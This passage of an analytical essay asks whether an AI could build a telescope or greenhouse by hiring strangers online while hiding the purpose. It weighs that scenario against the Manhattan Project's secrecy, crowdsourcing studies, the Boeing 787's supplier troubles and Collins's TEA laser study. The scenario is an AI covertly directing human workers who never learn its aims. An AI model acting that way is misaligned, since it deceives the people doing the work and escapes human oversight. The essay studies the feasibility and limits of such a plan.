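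The army had considered the danger and dismissed it because the plant would never hold enough purified uranium for a bomb. It did not know that in water a far smaller amount could start a reaction that would kill the people nearby. The operators were following their instructions, but whoever wrote them did not know this, so inspectors checking more often for compliance would have found nothing wrong.

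Los Alamos worked out safe limits and sent Feynman to inspect. He found things were worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room but not the boxes in the next room, against the other side of the same wall. Each room could look acceptable to the people who worked in it.

A colonel wanted Feynman to give the plant only rules, without the physics. Feynman replied that people could not obey rules unless they understood how the thing worked, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant otherwise. The colonel agreed, and Feynman explained the hazard to the generals and the company's managers and technical staff. They set up groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign the plants.

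Feynman believed that the plant would have blown up if nobody had paid attention, but since the colonel gave way, nobody found out whether rules alone would have worked. Feynman also didn't lecture to the operators at the dials, who presumably did get rules. The story does support the claim that engineers who know only the rules can't extend them to a plant that doesn't exist yet. These engineers had to design new buildings, and for that they needed to know why the boxes had to be apart.

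They still made mistakes even when they knew the reason. When Feynman came back to look at the new design, he was too embarrassed to ask what a symbol on the blueprints meant, so he pointed to one and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and realized he had found a real fault.

He tells a simpler story about instructions from the first months at Los Alamos. A colleague went to find out why the laboratory wasn't ready, and learned that the builders had finished the theatre and the other buildings they understood but had no clear instructions for a physics laboratory. So the colleague stood on the site and decided how much gas and water it needed. The builders could build a theatre without knowing about the bomb because they had seen theatres before.

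### Keeping the posts filled

The project lost workers at a remarkable rate. The Manhattan District's history gives the average monthly turnover at three of its operations.

| Operation | Period | Monthly turnover | Share of dismissals that were for absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford construction | April to June 1944 | 20% | 76% |
| Oak Ridge construction | February to April 1944 | 17% | 72% |
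| Tennessee Eastman, running Y-12 | January to March 1945 | 6.6% | 63% |

Each of these turnover rates covers only three months, though Wellerstein treats them as averages for the whole project. If Hanford's rate had held for six months and everyone had been equally likely to leave, only 26% of the original builders would have remained. Under the same assumptions, 66% of the original workers would have remained at Tennessee Eastman, which helps explain why training operators was worthwhile.

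It is hard to tell how much of this came from secrecy. The District says that turnover and absence were above the peacetime normal on most war projects. The builders who resigned from Hanford mostly gave ordinary reasons: 26% were ill, 19% were moving elsewhere, 14% had another job and 13% disliked the working conditions. The table lists nobody who resigned because they did not know what they were building, though many of those who left for another job could have been bored.

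The Manhattan District listed security among the things that made workers harder to keep. Other war industries could tell a riveter that his aeroplane was going to win the war. The District could not tell its workers that theirs was the most urgent programme in the country, so it had to rely on general appeals to patriotism in company newspapers, on billboards and in cinema trailers.

The project also lost workers because of secrecy. By the District's figures, about 14% of the dismissals at Tennessee Eastman were for security, or roughly 0.4% of the staff each month. Several operators described colleagues who suddenly disappeared, often because they had been too curious about the work. A woman who had seen that happen might well hesitate to ask why a dial had to stay where it was.

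To replace the people who left, the District used powers that no private employer has. It had the country's highest priority for labour, and the War Manpower Commission could release workers to it over their employers' protests. When the District needed 2,500 more electricians, the War Department arranged to borrow them from other firms for 90 days at a time. Anyone who quit while still needed could be barred from other work for 60 days. The District also had to ask draft boards to spare its workers without explaining why they mattered, and the boards usually agreed.

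The project also tried to make people want to stay. The army built housing, cinemas, tennis courts and bowling alleys, subsidised buses, opened nursery schools and persuaded local shops to stay open at night. From August 1943, interviewers tried to persuade people who were leaving to stay or take another job on the site. Pay may have mattered more than any of this. When DuPont cut the working week at Hanford from 58 hours to 48, turnover among pipefitters and electricians rose sharply. General Groves, who ran the project, ordered a 54-hour week. With more overtime pay, fewer people left and more joined.

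The Manhattan Project had spent $2.19 billion by the end of 1946, according to a monthly table from a standard history that a reader posted under Wellerstein's article. Y-12 alone cost $427 million. The table does not list housing, recruitment or security separately, so it doesn't show how much it cost to keep the workers uninformed.

### What a remote employer would lack

An AI that hires strangers online would avoid some of these costs. Its workers live at home, so it doesn't have to build them a town, and it can advertise a job in seven states without sending a recruiter to any of them. It might also have plenty of money, and the 54-hour week suggests that pay can substitute for a fair amount of patriotism. Pay is less likely to make people accept not being told what they are making. Workers at Oak Ridge could assume that their government had a good reason for secrecy in wartime, but a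 carpenter has no such reason to trust an anonymous customer.

The AI cannot draw on state authority, and long employment is difficult to combine with small tasks for strangers. Tennessee Eastman could train school leavers to be excellent operators because most of them stayed for months at the same controls. Someone hired for an afternoon doesn't have time to acquire that tacit knowledge. The AI could offer steady work instead, but the worker would then have months to wonder what the work was for.

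The people who knew what the project was making would be the hardest to replace, because they were on the site. Lawrence's team learned to run the machines by running them. Segrè happened to see the tank when he came about the measurements. An AI could ask for photographs of every room at Oak Ridge and still not notice that boxes in neighboring rooms were close together, unless it also asked which rooms shared a wall.

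The project could also relax its secrecy when secrecy got in the way. Oppenheimer got permission for one lecture, and a colonel allowed the other after five minutes' thought, because the army could trust both groups with part of the secret. In the pure form of the AI scenario, no human may know the purpose, so the AI would have to find the boxes and speed up the calculations without telling anyone why the work mattered.

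## Experiments on Mechanical Turk: small tasks, strangers and withheld purposes

Feynman's calculating group got a lecture, a new manager and a new way of running problems within a few months, so nobody can say how much difference the lecture made on its own. Researchers who hire people online can change the explanation and keep the rest of the job the same. Many have used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where companies and individuals post small tasks, such as labelling an image or transcribing a recording, and strangers do them for a few cents each. In the early 2010s hundreds of thousands of people worked there, and a typical employer knew workers only by number and never exchanged messages with them.

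### The same images, with and without a reason

For *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), Chandler and Kapelner hired 2,471 people in the United States and India to mark cells in medical images. The workers did not know they were in an experiment. Each image had 90 cells and took about five minutes. They earned 10 cents for the first image, 9 for the second, and so on down to 2 cents, and could stop whenever they liked.

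Every worker watched a three-minute instructional video and took a short quiz. The first group's video included thanks and an explanation that researchers had more images of tumour cells than they could label and needed help from ordinary people. The second group's video had the same instructions without the thanks or explanation, and referred to the cells as "objects of interest". The third group wasn't told the purpose either, and was warned that nobody would keep their results.

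| | Medical purpose | No purpose | Results discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled five or more | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Average images, among those who labelled any | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| Average earnings per hour | $1.34 | $1.41 | $1.49 |

The middle column corresponds to an employer who keeps the purpose secret. Fewer people start work, and those who do stop sooner. On these averages, an employer who wanted 1,000 labelled images would have to recruit about 174 people if it gave the medical purpose and about 215 if it gave none. In a market this large, it could find the extra people just by leaving the advertisement up longer or paying slightly more.

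Telling workers the purpose of the task hardly changed the quality of their work. When Chandler and Kapelner gave every image equal weight, workers who knew the purpose were only 0.7 percentage points more accurate than those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. American workers may have improved by about four points, but Indian workers did not improve.

The workers whose results were thrown away were about seven points less accurate than the group given no purpose. They had less reason to be careful, because nobody was going to check their work. This fits Holmstrom's account of hidden action better than any theory about meaning, especially since these workers did not rate the task as significantly less meaningful in a survey afterwards. On simple tasks, expecting a check seems to matter much more than knowing the goal.

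The experiment could understate the effect of giving workers a purpose, for two reasons. First, some people in the group given no purpose guessed it anyway. One wrote that he had assumed the objects were cells, and another suggested that the employer try similar work in pathology. Second, the researchers couldn't measure the accuracy of people who quit before finishing an image, and they suspect that those who left after the warning would have done worse than those who stayed.

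### Why simple tasks need no stated purpose

The experiment helps answer the objection about uninformed workers by suggesting that, for a simple task, the instructions can contain everything about the purpose that affects how to do the work. A worker has to click on the middle of each dot whether she knows the dots are tumour cells or thinks they are grains of rice.

The medical story gave the workers a motive but no information they could use, and the instructions for marking a cell were otherwise identical. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about workers like the telescope's painter, who lacked information rather than motivation.

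Somebody also had to work out that clicking on the centres was the right task. Breast cancer researchers had originally used the labelling software, and they understood what they needed from an image. As with a machinist's drawing, the workers could do the job without this knowledge because the designers had it. An AI that knew enough about cells could also have designed the task, and these results suggest it would have lost little by not telling the workers about the cells.

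### Three edits in ten

Results are worse for tasks with no single right answer. Bernstein, Little and colleagues built Soylent, an add-in for Microsoft Word that they first presented in 2010. It sends a paragraph to Mechanical Turk, where workers shorten it, proofread it or carry out some other request. The team counted more than 10,000 workers and 2,500 different tasks over the project.

About 30% of one worker's unchecked edits on an open-ended task were poor, according to a post on a Virginia Tech course blog, *Soylent: not the beverage, the MS Word add-in*. Some workers did as little as they could, while others did far more than asked and introduced new mistakes.

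The team's remedy was find-fix-verify. Several workers read the paragraph and mark places that need work. Where enough of them agree, a second group proposes changes, and a third group votes out the bad ones. Because workers don't fix the problems they find or approve their own fixes, no one worker can do too little or too much.

With five people at each of the three stages, one paragraph takes fifteen workers instead of one, and each stage has to wait for the one before it. Kittur (2015), in a commentary published with a later version of the paper, puts the wait for workers to accept the tasks at about 20 minutes, which was most of the total time. He adds that researchers had since cut recruitment time to seconds by paying people to be on call. For a project that lasts months, the delay on this kind of work is trivial.

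The checking helped a great deal but left many faults. *Reflection on “Soylent: A Word Processor with a Crowd Inside”*, another post on the course blog, reports that the proofreading tool was 67% accurate and that workers delivered what the user intended in 88% of custom requests. The form for custom requests was already designed to prevent misunderstandings by asking for an example of the finished work, showing the user what the worker would see, and offering a trial run on one sentence.

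These figures allow a rough comparison with the greenhouse, where an invented 80% of workers did each step properly. If 70% did so, and the check caught 67% of the faults, the earlier formula would give a 50-step greenhouse about one chance in 750 of being sound. Both figures come from editing and proofreading, so they can't be applied directly to glaziers. But they suggest that 80% was not too low a guess for work that takes some judgement, and that a check by strangers can catch far fewer faults than the 90% or 99% the greenhouse needs.

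Rejected work is also easier to discard in text than in a physical project such as a greenhouse. When the third group rejects an edit, the original paragraph is still there, but a hole drilled in a telescope tube remains after inspectors reject it.

An AI today could do most of Soylent's editing itself, but it might still use find-fix-verify. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) reviews 107 papers to see which crowdsourcing methods could organise a series of requests to language models. An AI could run find-fix-verify on its own drawings before sending them to anyone. In the greenhouse, this might catch the missing gap between glass and frame at almost no cost, but it would not reveal that the ground on the site is softer than the drawing assumes.

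### What a vote can settle

Employers on Mechanical Turk often give the same question to several people and take the most common answer. If each worker can tell a cell from a smudge 80% of the time, the majority answer will be right 90% of the time with three workers, 94% with five and 99% with eleven. Answers cost a few cents each, and a program can count them.

Combining several workers' answers only works if the workers make their mistakes independently. If the instructions don't mention cells that are half outside the picture, most workers may make the same wrong guess about them, and asking more people will only make that guess look more certain. AI tools can cause the same problem. If eleven workers all paste the picture into the same chatbot, the employer pays for eleven answers but gets only one independent opinion. This would be especially wasteful for an AI employer, which could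 have consulted the chatbot itself.

Physical work is harder to check by majority vote. A footing can't be dug separately by five people. The AI could have five people each make a telescope tube and keep one that matched the majority, but it would have to buy all five tubes and pay someone to measure them. Matching tubes would also show only that the drillers had followed the drawing, which could itself be wrong.

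For some parts, the majority result doesn't show which ones are right, because that depends on the other parts they have to fit. Suppose four of five hand-polished mirrors have a focal length of 1,000 millimetres and the fifth has 1,200. The fifth still works if the tube is made to fit it.

An AI could still get people to vote on pictures of physical work. Five carpenters judging from a photograph whether a joint is tight are doing much the same job as people who label cells. They would probably catch many visible faults, but they would miss any that the photograph doesn't show.

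### Articles by people who never spoke

Labelling and editing involve very little joining of one worker's output to another's. In *CrowdForge*, Kittur, Smus and colleagues (2011) tried to get complex work out of Mechanical Turk by making the joining a task too. Their system uses three operations, partition, map and reduce. To produce an encyclopedia article, for example, one worker can divide the subject into headings (partition), others can collect facts for each heading (map), and another can turn each heading's facts into a paragraph (reduce). The operations can be nested if a heading is too big.

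According to Carnegie Mellon University, where the team worked, the articles compared well with ones by single authors and with entries in Simple English Wikipedia, the edition for readers with limited English. The writers never spoke to each other, so this is good evidence that strangers can produce coherent work without talking.

An article is an easier case than a telescope, however, because a mistake in the section on a city's transport does not damage the section on its history, and a reader can find most faults just by reading. Most people also know roughly what an encyclopedia article looks like, so someone writing a paragraph from a list of facts about a city can guess what it is for. The builders at Los Alamos had the same advantage when they built the theatre. The outline is probably the riskiest step, since a bad one affects every paragraph under it, but asking several people for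 outlines and letting others choose among them is cheap.

Kittur's group later worked on jobs that nobody could keep in mind as a whole. Campus Technology's *Research Project Mixes Humans and Machines for Better Crowdsourcing* (2016) reports that such work tends to be delayed when more than one person oversees it, and may collapse if the main overseer leaves. To solve this, the group built a prototype that gathered information from many workers and assigned new tasks based on what earlier workers had found. The software kept the overview, as it would in the AI scenario. But the task was to combine information, so everything the software had to track reached it as text.

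### Plans that had to change

At Stanford, Bernstein, Melissa Valentine and Daniela Retelny moved to projects such as designing software, and hired specialists from the freelance site Upwork instead of anonymous workers from Mechanical Turk. At first they kept the fixed plans. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* (2014), Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues divided projects into linked tasks with planned handoffs between experts. These teams needed half the working time of teams that managed themselves, which may have been because they spent less time discussing what to do next.

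The fixed plans kept failing when the team tried them on more open-ended projects in pilots for its next study, because nobody could list all the tasks beforehand. Bernstein says in Stanford News' *Stanford researchers develop crowdsourcing software to convene rapid, on-demand 'flash organizations'* that open-ended goals can't be split into thousands of independent parts. Retelny (2017) adds in her doctoral thesis, *Expert crowdsourcing with flash teams and organizations*, that the work needs deep knowledge of the subject, so not just anyone can do the pieces.

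The three researchers made the general case in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017). Unsigned study notes from 1Cademy, which seem to summarise that paper, explain what went wrong. When someone early in the sequence dropped out, everyone after them had to wait for a replacement (*Workflows Make it Difficult to Respond to Contingencies*, 2021). People early in the sequence also made design decisions that didn't suit the later steps, because the two groups rarely talked. Workers sometimes saw a better option but couldn't change the plan, and the structure encouraged them to think about their own step rather than the final product (*Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting*, 2021).

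Some of the remedies in 1Cademy's *Supporting Adaptation in Existing Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2021) don't require workers to know the project's purpose. Workers could press a panic button when a task seems wrong, or send a faulty piece back to an earlier stage. The assembler of "item 7" could use the button to report the leftover mirror if he thought it was odd. The notes also propose telling workers how the whole sequence fits together and what it assumes, so that they can foresee how their choices will affect the people after them. A principal with a secret project could tell them only part of this.

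### What people did when they knew the goal

Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, in *Flash Organizations* (2017), replaced the fixed plan with something like a temporary company. They gave three outside leaders a budget, six weeks and a program called Foundry, which hired people from Upwork into roles and teams. A medical student wanted an app that ambulance crews could use to report injuries to a hospital on the way there. The makers of a storytelling card game wanted the cards and a companion app. A member of a technology lab at Accenture, a consulting firm, wanted a website for planning client workshops.

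In less than five minutes, Foundry showed each newcomer the organisation's purpose, the details of their role, and which tasks came before and after theirs. Anyone could then propose a change to the plan, and the person one level up decided whether to accept it.

All three projects finished on time, and independent reviewers judged the results at least average for their kind. The 93 skilled workers did 639 tasks in 3,261 hours for $89,445, or about $27 an hour. That is nearly twenty times what the cell-labellers earned on Mechanical Turk. Automatic hiring took a median of 14 minutes, but only because the researchers had already tested the applicants with sample jobs lasting one to three hours.

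The plans changed 566 times, or almost once for every task. Several of the changes came from people who could see what the product needed. The programmers working on the ambulance app pointed out that it could not work without a back end, the part of the software that stores and sends the data, so the student hired three people to build one. The back end was the equivalent of the telescope's missing bracket. Tests with local users then showed that the app did not suit the most serious injuries, and the redesign added 15 tasks. A marketing worker realised that a web page about jobs would be more useful as a page about the app's features.

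Adapting also had drawbacks. Some workers complained that the leaders kept changing things when they should have planned better, and the Accenture project had to settle for a less ambitious website to stay within its budget and schedule.

The study can't show how much knowing the goal contributed. It had no comparison group, and its workers also had specialist skills, good pay, team leaders and a chat channel, which microtask workers usually lack. Valentine and colleagues claim only that such organisations are possible. To measure how secrecy affects a demanding project, researchers would have to run the ambulance project twice with equally skilled people and tell only one group the goal.

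It is also unclear how many of the changes ordinary workers proposed. Team leaders proposed 68%. The paper's text attributes 22% to ordinary workers and 9% to the three leaders, but the totals from its breakdown by project are the reverse. On either count, people in charge of others proposed more than three quarters of the changes, which is encouraging for the AI scenario. An AI manager could revise a plan 566 times without tiring, and it would probably not need a programmer to tell it that an app requires a back end. The failure of fixed plans is therefore weaker evidence against an AI that supervises continuously than against one that writes all the instructions on the first day.

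But the team leaders were freelancers who knew the goal, and a manager can only respond to problems that someone reports. The student learned that his app failed for serious injuries because the people who tried it knew it was for ambulances. If he had asked strangers to test screens with number fields without saying what they were for, they could have told him that a button was too small, but they probably wouldn't have known that searching for it could delay care for a dying patient.

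The leaders also tended to rehire the same people, which saved them from explaining everything again. *Huddler* (Salehi, McCabe and colleagues, 2016) calls familiarity among members a fundamental condition for effective teams, and presents a system for bringing the same crowd workers back together even when their availability is unpredictable. An employer that wants to keep the pieces of a project separate has a reason to hire different people each time. Even then, it can't count on the pieces staying separate, because crowd workers who never meet through the platform still trade information about tasks and employers on forums, by phone and in person, and sometimes work together.

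## The Boeing 787: coordination failures among suppliers who knew the goal

Dividing a project among many parties causes trouble even when the principal hides nothing. Studying a divided project without secrecy is one way to tell how much of a secret project's cost would come from the secrecy. The Boeing 787 Dreamliner, which Boeing began selling in December 2003, is a well-documented example. Its suppliers were mostly established aerospace firms with contracts, and they knew they were building an airliner. Boeing still delivered the first one more than three years late.

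The nearest thing to secrecy came from American export controls on defence technology. Boeing's staff could talk to foreign suppliers only in designated conference rooms, with a separate room for each country, according to *From the start, Boeing 787 program was rushed*, an Associated Press story in The Daily Herald based on interviews with a dozen former employees. These restrictions made conversation harder, but everybody knew what the parts were for.

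### What Boeing handed over

Boeing had long bought parts from other firms and sent them detailed blueprints. For the 787, it instead gave suppliers looser specifications and had them draw the blueprints themselves, according to Michael Hiltzik's Los Angeles Times column *787 Dreamliner teaches Boeing costly lesson on outsourcing*. Boeing also let outside firms design and build the wings for the first time.

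Boeing's directors would approve the 787 only if other firms shared the risk, so the suppliers agreed to cover half of the estimated $10 billion development cost. That gave them a stake in the finished plane, which an unwitting gig worker, such as the man who dug the greenhouse's footings, can't have in his project.

Peterson (2011) puts the number of partners at about 50 in *A wing and a prayer*, a special report for Reuters. Many had subcontractors, and a union official who used to assemble Boeing fuselages told Peterson that even the suppliers didn't necessarily control where parts were made. There were therefore at least two tiers of firms below Boeing, and probably more in places.

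Alenia in Italy and Fuji and Kawasaki in Japan made four fuselage sections and sent them to North Charleston, South Carolina. There, Global Aeronautica joined them and installed wiring and ducts, while Vought Aircraft Industries built the two rear sections next door. FlightGlobal reports that each site had a small, highly trained staff who could approve their own work. Boeing's plan differed in this respect from Soylent's design, which had separate people make and approve each correction.

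Everything then went to Boeing's plant in Everett, near Seattle, where its workers would join the large sections. The sections would arrive with their equipment already installed, and each remaining job would come as a kit containing every part and fastener.

### An engineer's warning

L. J. Hart-Smith, a senior engineer in Boeing's research unit, had described many of the dangers before the 787 existed. In *Out-Sourced Profits*, Hart-Smith (2001) drew on his years at Douglas Aircraft, which had outsourced much of the work on its DC-10 airliner. He argued that outsourcing creates new work for the buyer. The buyer has to write a fuller specification, because colleagues in one factory can sort out an omission between themselves, while an outside supplier will want a change to the contract. The buyer also needs its own inspectors, managers and sometimes engineers at the supplier's plant.

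He wrote that much of the unplanned cost came from large pieces that would not fit together because earlier work had used up all the tolerance, the small error in size that a drawing allows. Suppose ten greenhouse panes, each meant to be 600 millimetres wide, have to fit side by side in an opening of 6,005 millimetres, and the drawing allows each pane to be one millimetre too wide or too narrow. If the errors are random, they will mostly cancel. But if the cutter's guide is set slightly wide, every pane may be 601 millimetres. Each pane would then pass inspection, but the row would be five millimetres too long for the opening.

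The earlier calculation, which multiplied the reliabilities of the steps, misses such faults because it assumes that a project is sound if every step is. To prevent them, somebody has to consider the whole row when setting the error limit for each pane. Halving that limit would make even the worst row fit, though the panes would probably cost more.

Hart-Smith also describes two British factories that shared the work on a wing. The Bristol factory had been sending loose parts to the Chester factory, and decided to take on more of the work by assembling the outer part of the wing first. The wing was tapered, so the finished outer part would not slide inside the inner part. Everyone involved knew they were building a wing, but they had changed the order of assembly without changing the design to suit it.

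Most of Hart-Smith's evidence consists of cases like this rather than measurements. He thought some outsourcing made sense, such as buying from specialists whose machines were more precise than the buyer's, and he called the market for jet engines close to ideal. The Seattle Times' *Boeing buzzes about 'source' of work* (2003) reports that the engineers and managers who first heard his paper received it well. He later told Hiltzik that everyone seemed to get the message except top management.

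### From missing bolts to buying a factory

The first 787's troubles at the final plant began with a shortage of fasteners, the bolts, nuts and similar parts that hold an aircraft together. FlightGlobal reported that the aircraft reached final assembly in May 2007 with thousands of temporary fasteners that workers would have to replace.

The shortage also changed the order of the work. A supplier that can't finish a job may pass the section on and leave the job to someone further down the line, which the industry calls travelled work. Mike Bair, who ran the programme, said in Design News' *Boeing Confirms 787 Delay, Fasteners, Flight Control Software Code Blamed* that the production system "was not designed to deal with traveled work". Everett received unfinished jobs instead of the expected kits. Bair's staff also spent a lot of time making sure the paperwork matched how the plane was actually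 being assembled.

In June, engineers found a gap of 0.3 inches (about eight millimetres) between the nose section and the fuselage section behind it. The Associated Press story doesn't give the cause, but it reports that Boeing sometimes discovered problems only when the parts came together at Everett.

Boeing showed the plane to a crowd of 15,000 on 8 July 2007, a date it chose because Americans write it 7/8/7. *What Boeing did right — and wrong on the 787* (Dunlop, 2009) reports that executives already knew the plane contained temporary parts and lacked wiring and systems it needed to fly. Mechanics then removed the engines, tail fin and doors to install what earlier stages had left out (AviationPros, *First 787 still missing parts*, 2007). Closing the plane's sections had made this fairly simple work much harder.

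Boeing couldn't see some of the problems because they were too far down the supply chain. Bair said in 2007 that some suppliers had passed their engineering on to their own subcontractors, which further weakened Boeing's supervision. Hiltzik adds that at least one major supplier had no engineering department when it won its contract, though this comes from an analysis by Airbus, Boeing's main competitor. Fortune traced most of the delay up to May 2008 to a handful of suppliers that couldn't increase production fast enough. Their parts ranged from small fasteners to whole sections of the rear fuselage.

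Boeing could have supervised its suppliers more closely. Jim Albaugh, who later ran its airliner business, said the company had given work to people who had never handled such technology and then failed to provide the necessary oversight. An AI with many cheap managers might avoid that mistake. If it hired every worker directly, it would also have no second tier of suppliers to oversee, unless workers secretly passed the work on. But it would then have to manage all the assembly that Boeing's partners handled, including many joints that could not be inspected remotely.

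In July 2009 Boeing agreed to pay $580 million for the Vought plant that made the rear sections. The Charleston Regional Development Alliance reports that Boeing also released Vought from repaying advances, which may be why Hiltzik gives a total of about $1 billion in cash and credit. Boeing later bought Alenia's half of Global Aeronautica. Hart-Smith had predicted that a company that depended on suppliers would end up buying them out if they ran into serious trouble.

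The purchase did not solve the problem at once. Factory sources later told the trade magazine Assembly that sections from North Charleston were still reaching Everett without some of their wiring and hydraulic lines.

Boeing planned to deliver the first 787 in May 2008, but All Nippon Airways, the first customer, took the plane on 25 September 2011, some 40 months late. *After 3 years, Boeing Dreamliner becomes reality* (International Business Times, 2011) cites a Seattle Times estimate that the programme had cost more than $32 billion by then, while analysts said a new jet typically cost closer to $15 billion. On those figures, the overrun was roughly $17 billion. This is only a rough guide, since the estimate covers manufacturing as well as development and Boeing declined to comment on it. The estimate also can't be compared directly with the planned $10 billion, which was for development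 alone.

### Too many changes at once

Not all of this was due to the division of work. The 787 was the first airliner with a body and wings made largely of carbon composites, and there were early problems moulding them. Reuters lists seven announced delays and gives supplier problems as a cause of three, one of which it also attributes to a strike at Boeing. The causes of the other delays include a late engine and production problems. Boeing says it changed the technology, the design tools and the supply chain at the same time, and for a while could not manage them all.

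The amount of outsourcing can't be the whole explanation either. Boeing told Reuters that it bought in 65% of the 787's airframe, about the same share as for its earlier 777. The biggest change was in who designed the parts and how far away they were when something went wrong. A technician who had worked on both planes said the difference in how the work flowed was "night and day". On older programmes, the engineers were in the same building and could deal with a problem quickly. When he ran out of a washer on the 787, he had to fill in paperwork and wait a day to get a single one. He belonged to a union that was losing jobs to the suppliers, so he had a reason to dislike the arrangement, but his account is consistent with Albaugh's.

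Other manufacturers did better with outsourcing. Kuhlmann, Reinhold and colleagues compared Embraer, Bombardier, Airbus and Boeing and found results ranging from great success to severe delays and lower quality.

The 787 recovered too. 24/7 Wall St.'s *What Does Boeing 787 Dreamliner Cost?* (2015) reports that Boeing was by then building ten a month. But the joints remained difficult. Boeing (2022) acknowledged that in 2020, after more than a decade of making the plane, it found that parts of some fuselage joins did not meet its specifications.

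This recovery is only limited encouragement for an AI, because Boeing could spread the cost of its early mistakes over hundreds of aircraft. Bair expected production to become normal only after 10 to 20 planes. Someone who wants a single telescope bears the full cost of the mistakes made on the first one, and can't benefit from that experience unless they can afford to build several for practice.

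Boeing's suppliers knew the goal, so none of the 787's overrun came from hiding it. The engineers at Everett could recognise a gap behind the cockpit as a fault without special instruction. A principal that divided a similar project and also hid its purpose would face the same problems where the parts meet, and would have to solve them with people who didn't know what was supposed to fit.

### Why a bolt maker need not know about the plane

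A defender of the AI scenario can reply that suppliers often don't know what their parts are for and can still make them well. A firm that makes standard bolts rarely learns whether they end up in a bus shelter or a washing machine, but the bolts still fit.

This is a good reply, and Herbert Simon's theory supports it. He argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that the parts within a unit affect one another strongly but the units affect each other only weakly. If a greenhouse has 50 parts and any of them might affect any other, the designer has 1,225 pairs to consider. If the designer groups the parts into five units of ten, and each unit meets each of the others at one agreed joint, there are 225 pairs inside the units and ten joints between them, for a total of 235. A worker who makes one unit can ignore everything beyond its joints.

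Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, who studied modular design in the computer industry, describe how firms let suppliers work separately. The designers first set visible rules that specify the units, how they connect and how to test them. Each supplier can then do as it likes inside its own unit. With these rules in place, suppliers need much less communication and often don't need to know what the final product is.

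Telescopes already benefit from this. Many eyepieces have a 1.25-inch barrel, so an AI could order one from a shop and expect it to fit any holder of that size. The maker doesn't need to know which telescope the eyepiece is for, but he designed the lenses knowing they would be used in a telescope. Makers of standard parts often know what kind of use a part is for, even when they don't know which product it will go into.

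As with the machinists' drawings, the reply is much weaker for a new design, because there are no earlier failures to learn from. The designer of a new joint has to guess which dimensions, loads and temperatures will matter, and the first full test may come when the parts are put together. Boeing had decades of experience with aircraft and still ended up with an eight-millimetre gap. Christopher Tang, who published a case study of the programme with Zimmerman in 2009, says in SupplyChainBrain's *Building Boeing's Dreamliner* that Boeing copied Toyota's tiered supply chain, but that Toyota had taken 50 years to fix the problems with it.

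Suppliers talked a great deal about the new 787 interfaces that went well. Rockwell Collins, which made the cockpit electronics, told Reuters that Boeing had brought suppliers in at the earliest stage and set up identical laboratories for engineers at the different companies, who were in constant communication. Rockwell Collins had a $3.5 billion contract to protect, so its praise should be treated with some caution. But if its account is right, the firms learned how their units would work together by sharing information about the whole system, which a secretive principal wants to avoid.

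An AI would have some advantages in writing the rules. It could check every drawing against all the others, which might have caught the Bristol factory's tapered wing. It could also choose a design that used as many standard parts as possible, so that few joints were new. But a drawing gives the intended size of a part, and real parts differ from it.

Aircraft makers deal with misaligned fuselage sections by deliberately leaving some joints unfinished. Hart-Smith explains that workers leave the skin and stiffeners unfastened near the end of a section so that workers at the final plant can adjust the two edges to each other. On the older 737, three finished sections always came out misaligned. Boeing later had one factory complete the whole fuselage, with separate upper and lower panels closing the gaps.

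Whoever makes that adjustment has to be able to see both sides and know what a good fit is. A telescope needs a similar final adjustment, when someone turns the screws behind the mirror until a star looks like a point. The AI could describe the screws without mentioning a telescope, but it would still have to tell the worker to look at a star.

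## Skilled hands-on work from written instructions: a laser and a laboratory trial

Someone adjusting a telescope mirror for the first time can read that the star should shrink to a point and still spend an evening turning the screws the wrong way. An experienced friend could show them how in a few minutes. An AI that hires strangers online can't send someone to demonstrate, so its remote instructions have to replace in-person training. Researchers have watched people try to do skilled work from such instructions, but those people, like Boeing's suppliers, knew exactly what they were making.

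### The laser that nobody built from the article

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. It was fairly small and inexpensive, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Collins (1974) followed the laboratories that tried to copy the laser. In the summer of 1971 he found seven in Britain that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed people at all of them. He later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come.

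Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting unpublished reports, though several had tried. Apart from the inventors, the laboratories that succeeded had all visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that already had a working laser. One contact was often not enough, and those that still failed got in touch again.

Some of the trouble was deliberate, because the laboratories were competing. A member of the Canadian group told Collins that an article always includes enough to show that you have done the thing, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Hosts answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask could miss the important points. An AI would have no reason to withhold technique from its own workers, so it could avoid this problem.

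But the people with working lasers didn't fully understand them either. One told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how his design worked. A source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be cut very precisely, which one British group found impossible. Another British group had filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins thinks that communication between the groups could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

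Everyone made the opposite mistake with one laser, whose success depended on an electrical property of its transformer that they thought insignificant. A scientist from the Canadian laboratory spotted this only because of his previous experience. An inspector working from the instructions would have rejected the banister rail and would have had no reason to check the transformer.

Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed. An AI that has read extensively about a craft but never practised it might fail to teach it for the same reason. But two cases are weak evidence, and an AI today could draw on the written and filmed experience of far more builders than any go-between could in 1971.

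Collins did not claim that building the laser from published sources was impossible. He also admitted that he had picked an unusually good case for showing his point, because the technique was new and much of the skill was visible in the apparatus. People copying an older device would probably have had an easier time.

### What personal contact passes on

The laser builders lacked tacit knowledge. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, defines it as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on through personal contact but can't, or don't, set out in formulae, diagrams or instructions. Some of this knowledge could be written down if somebody realised it was important.

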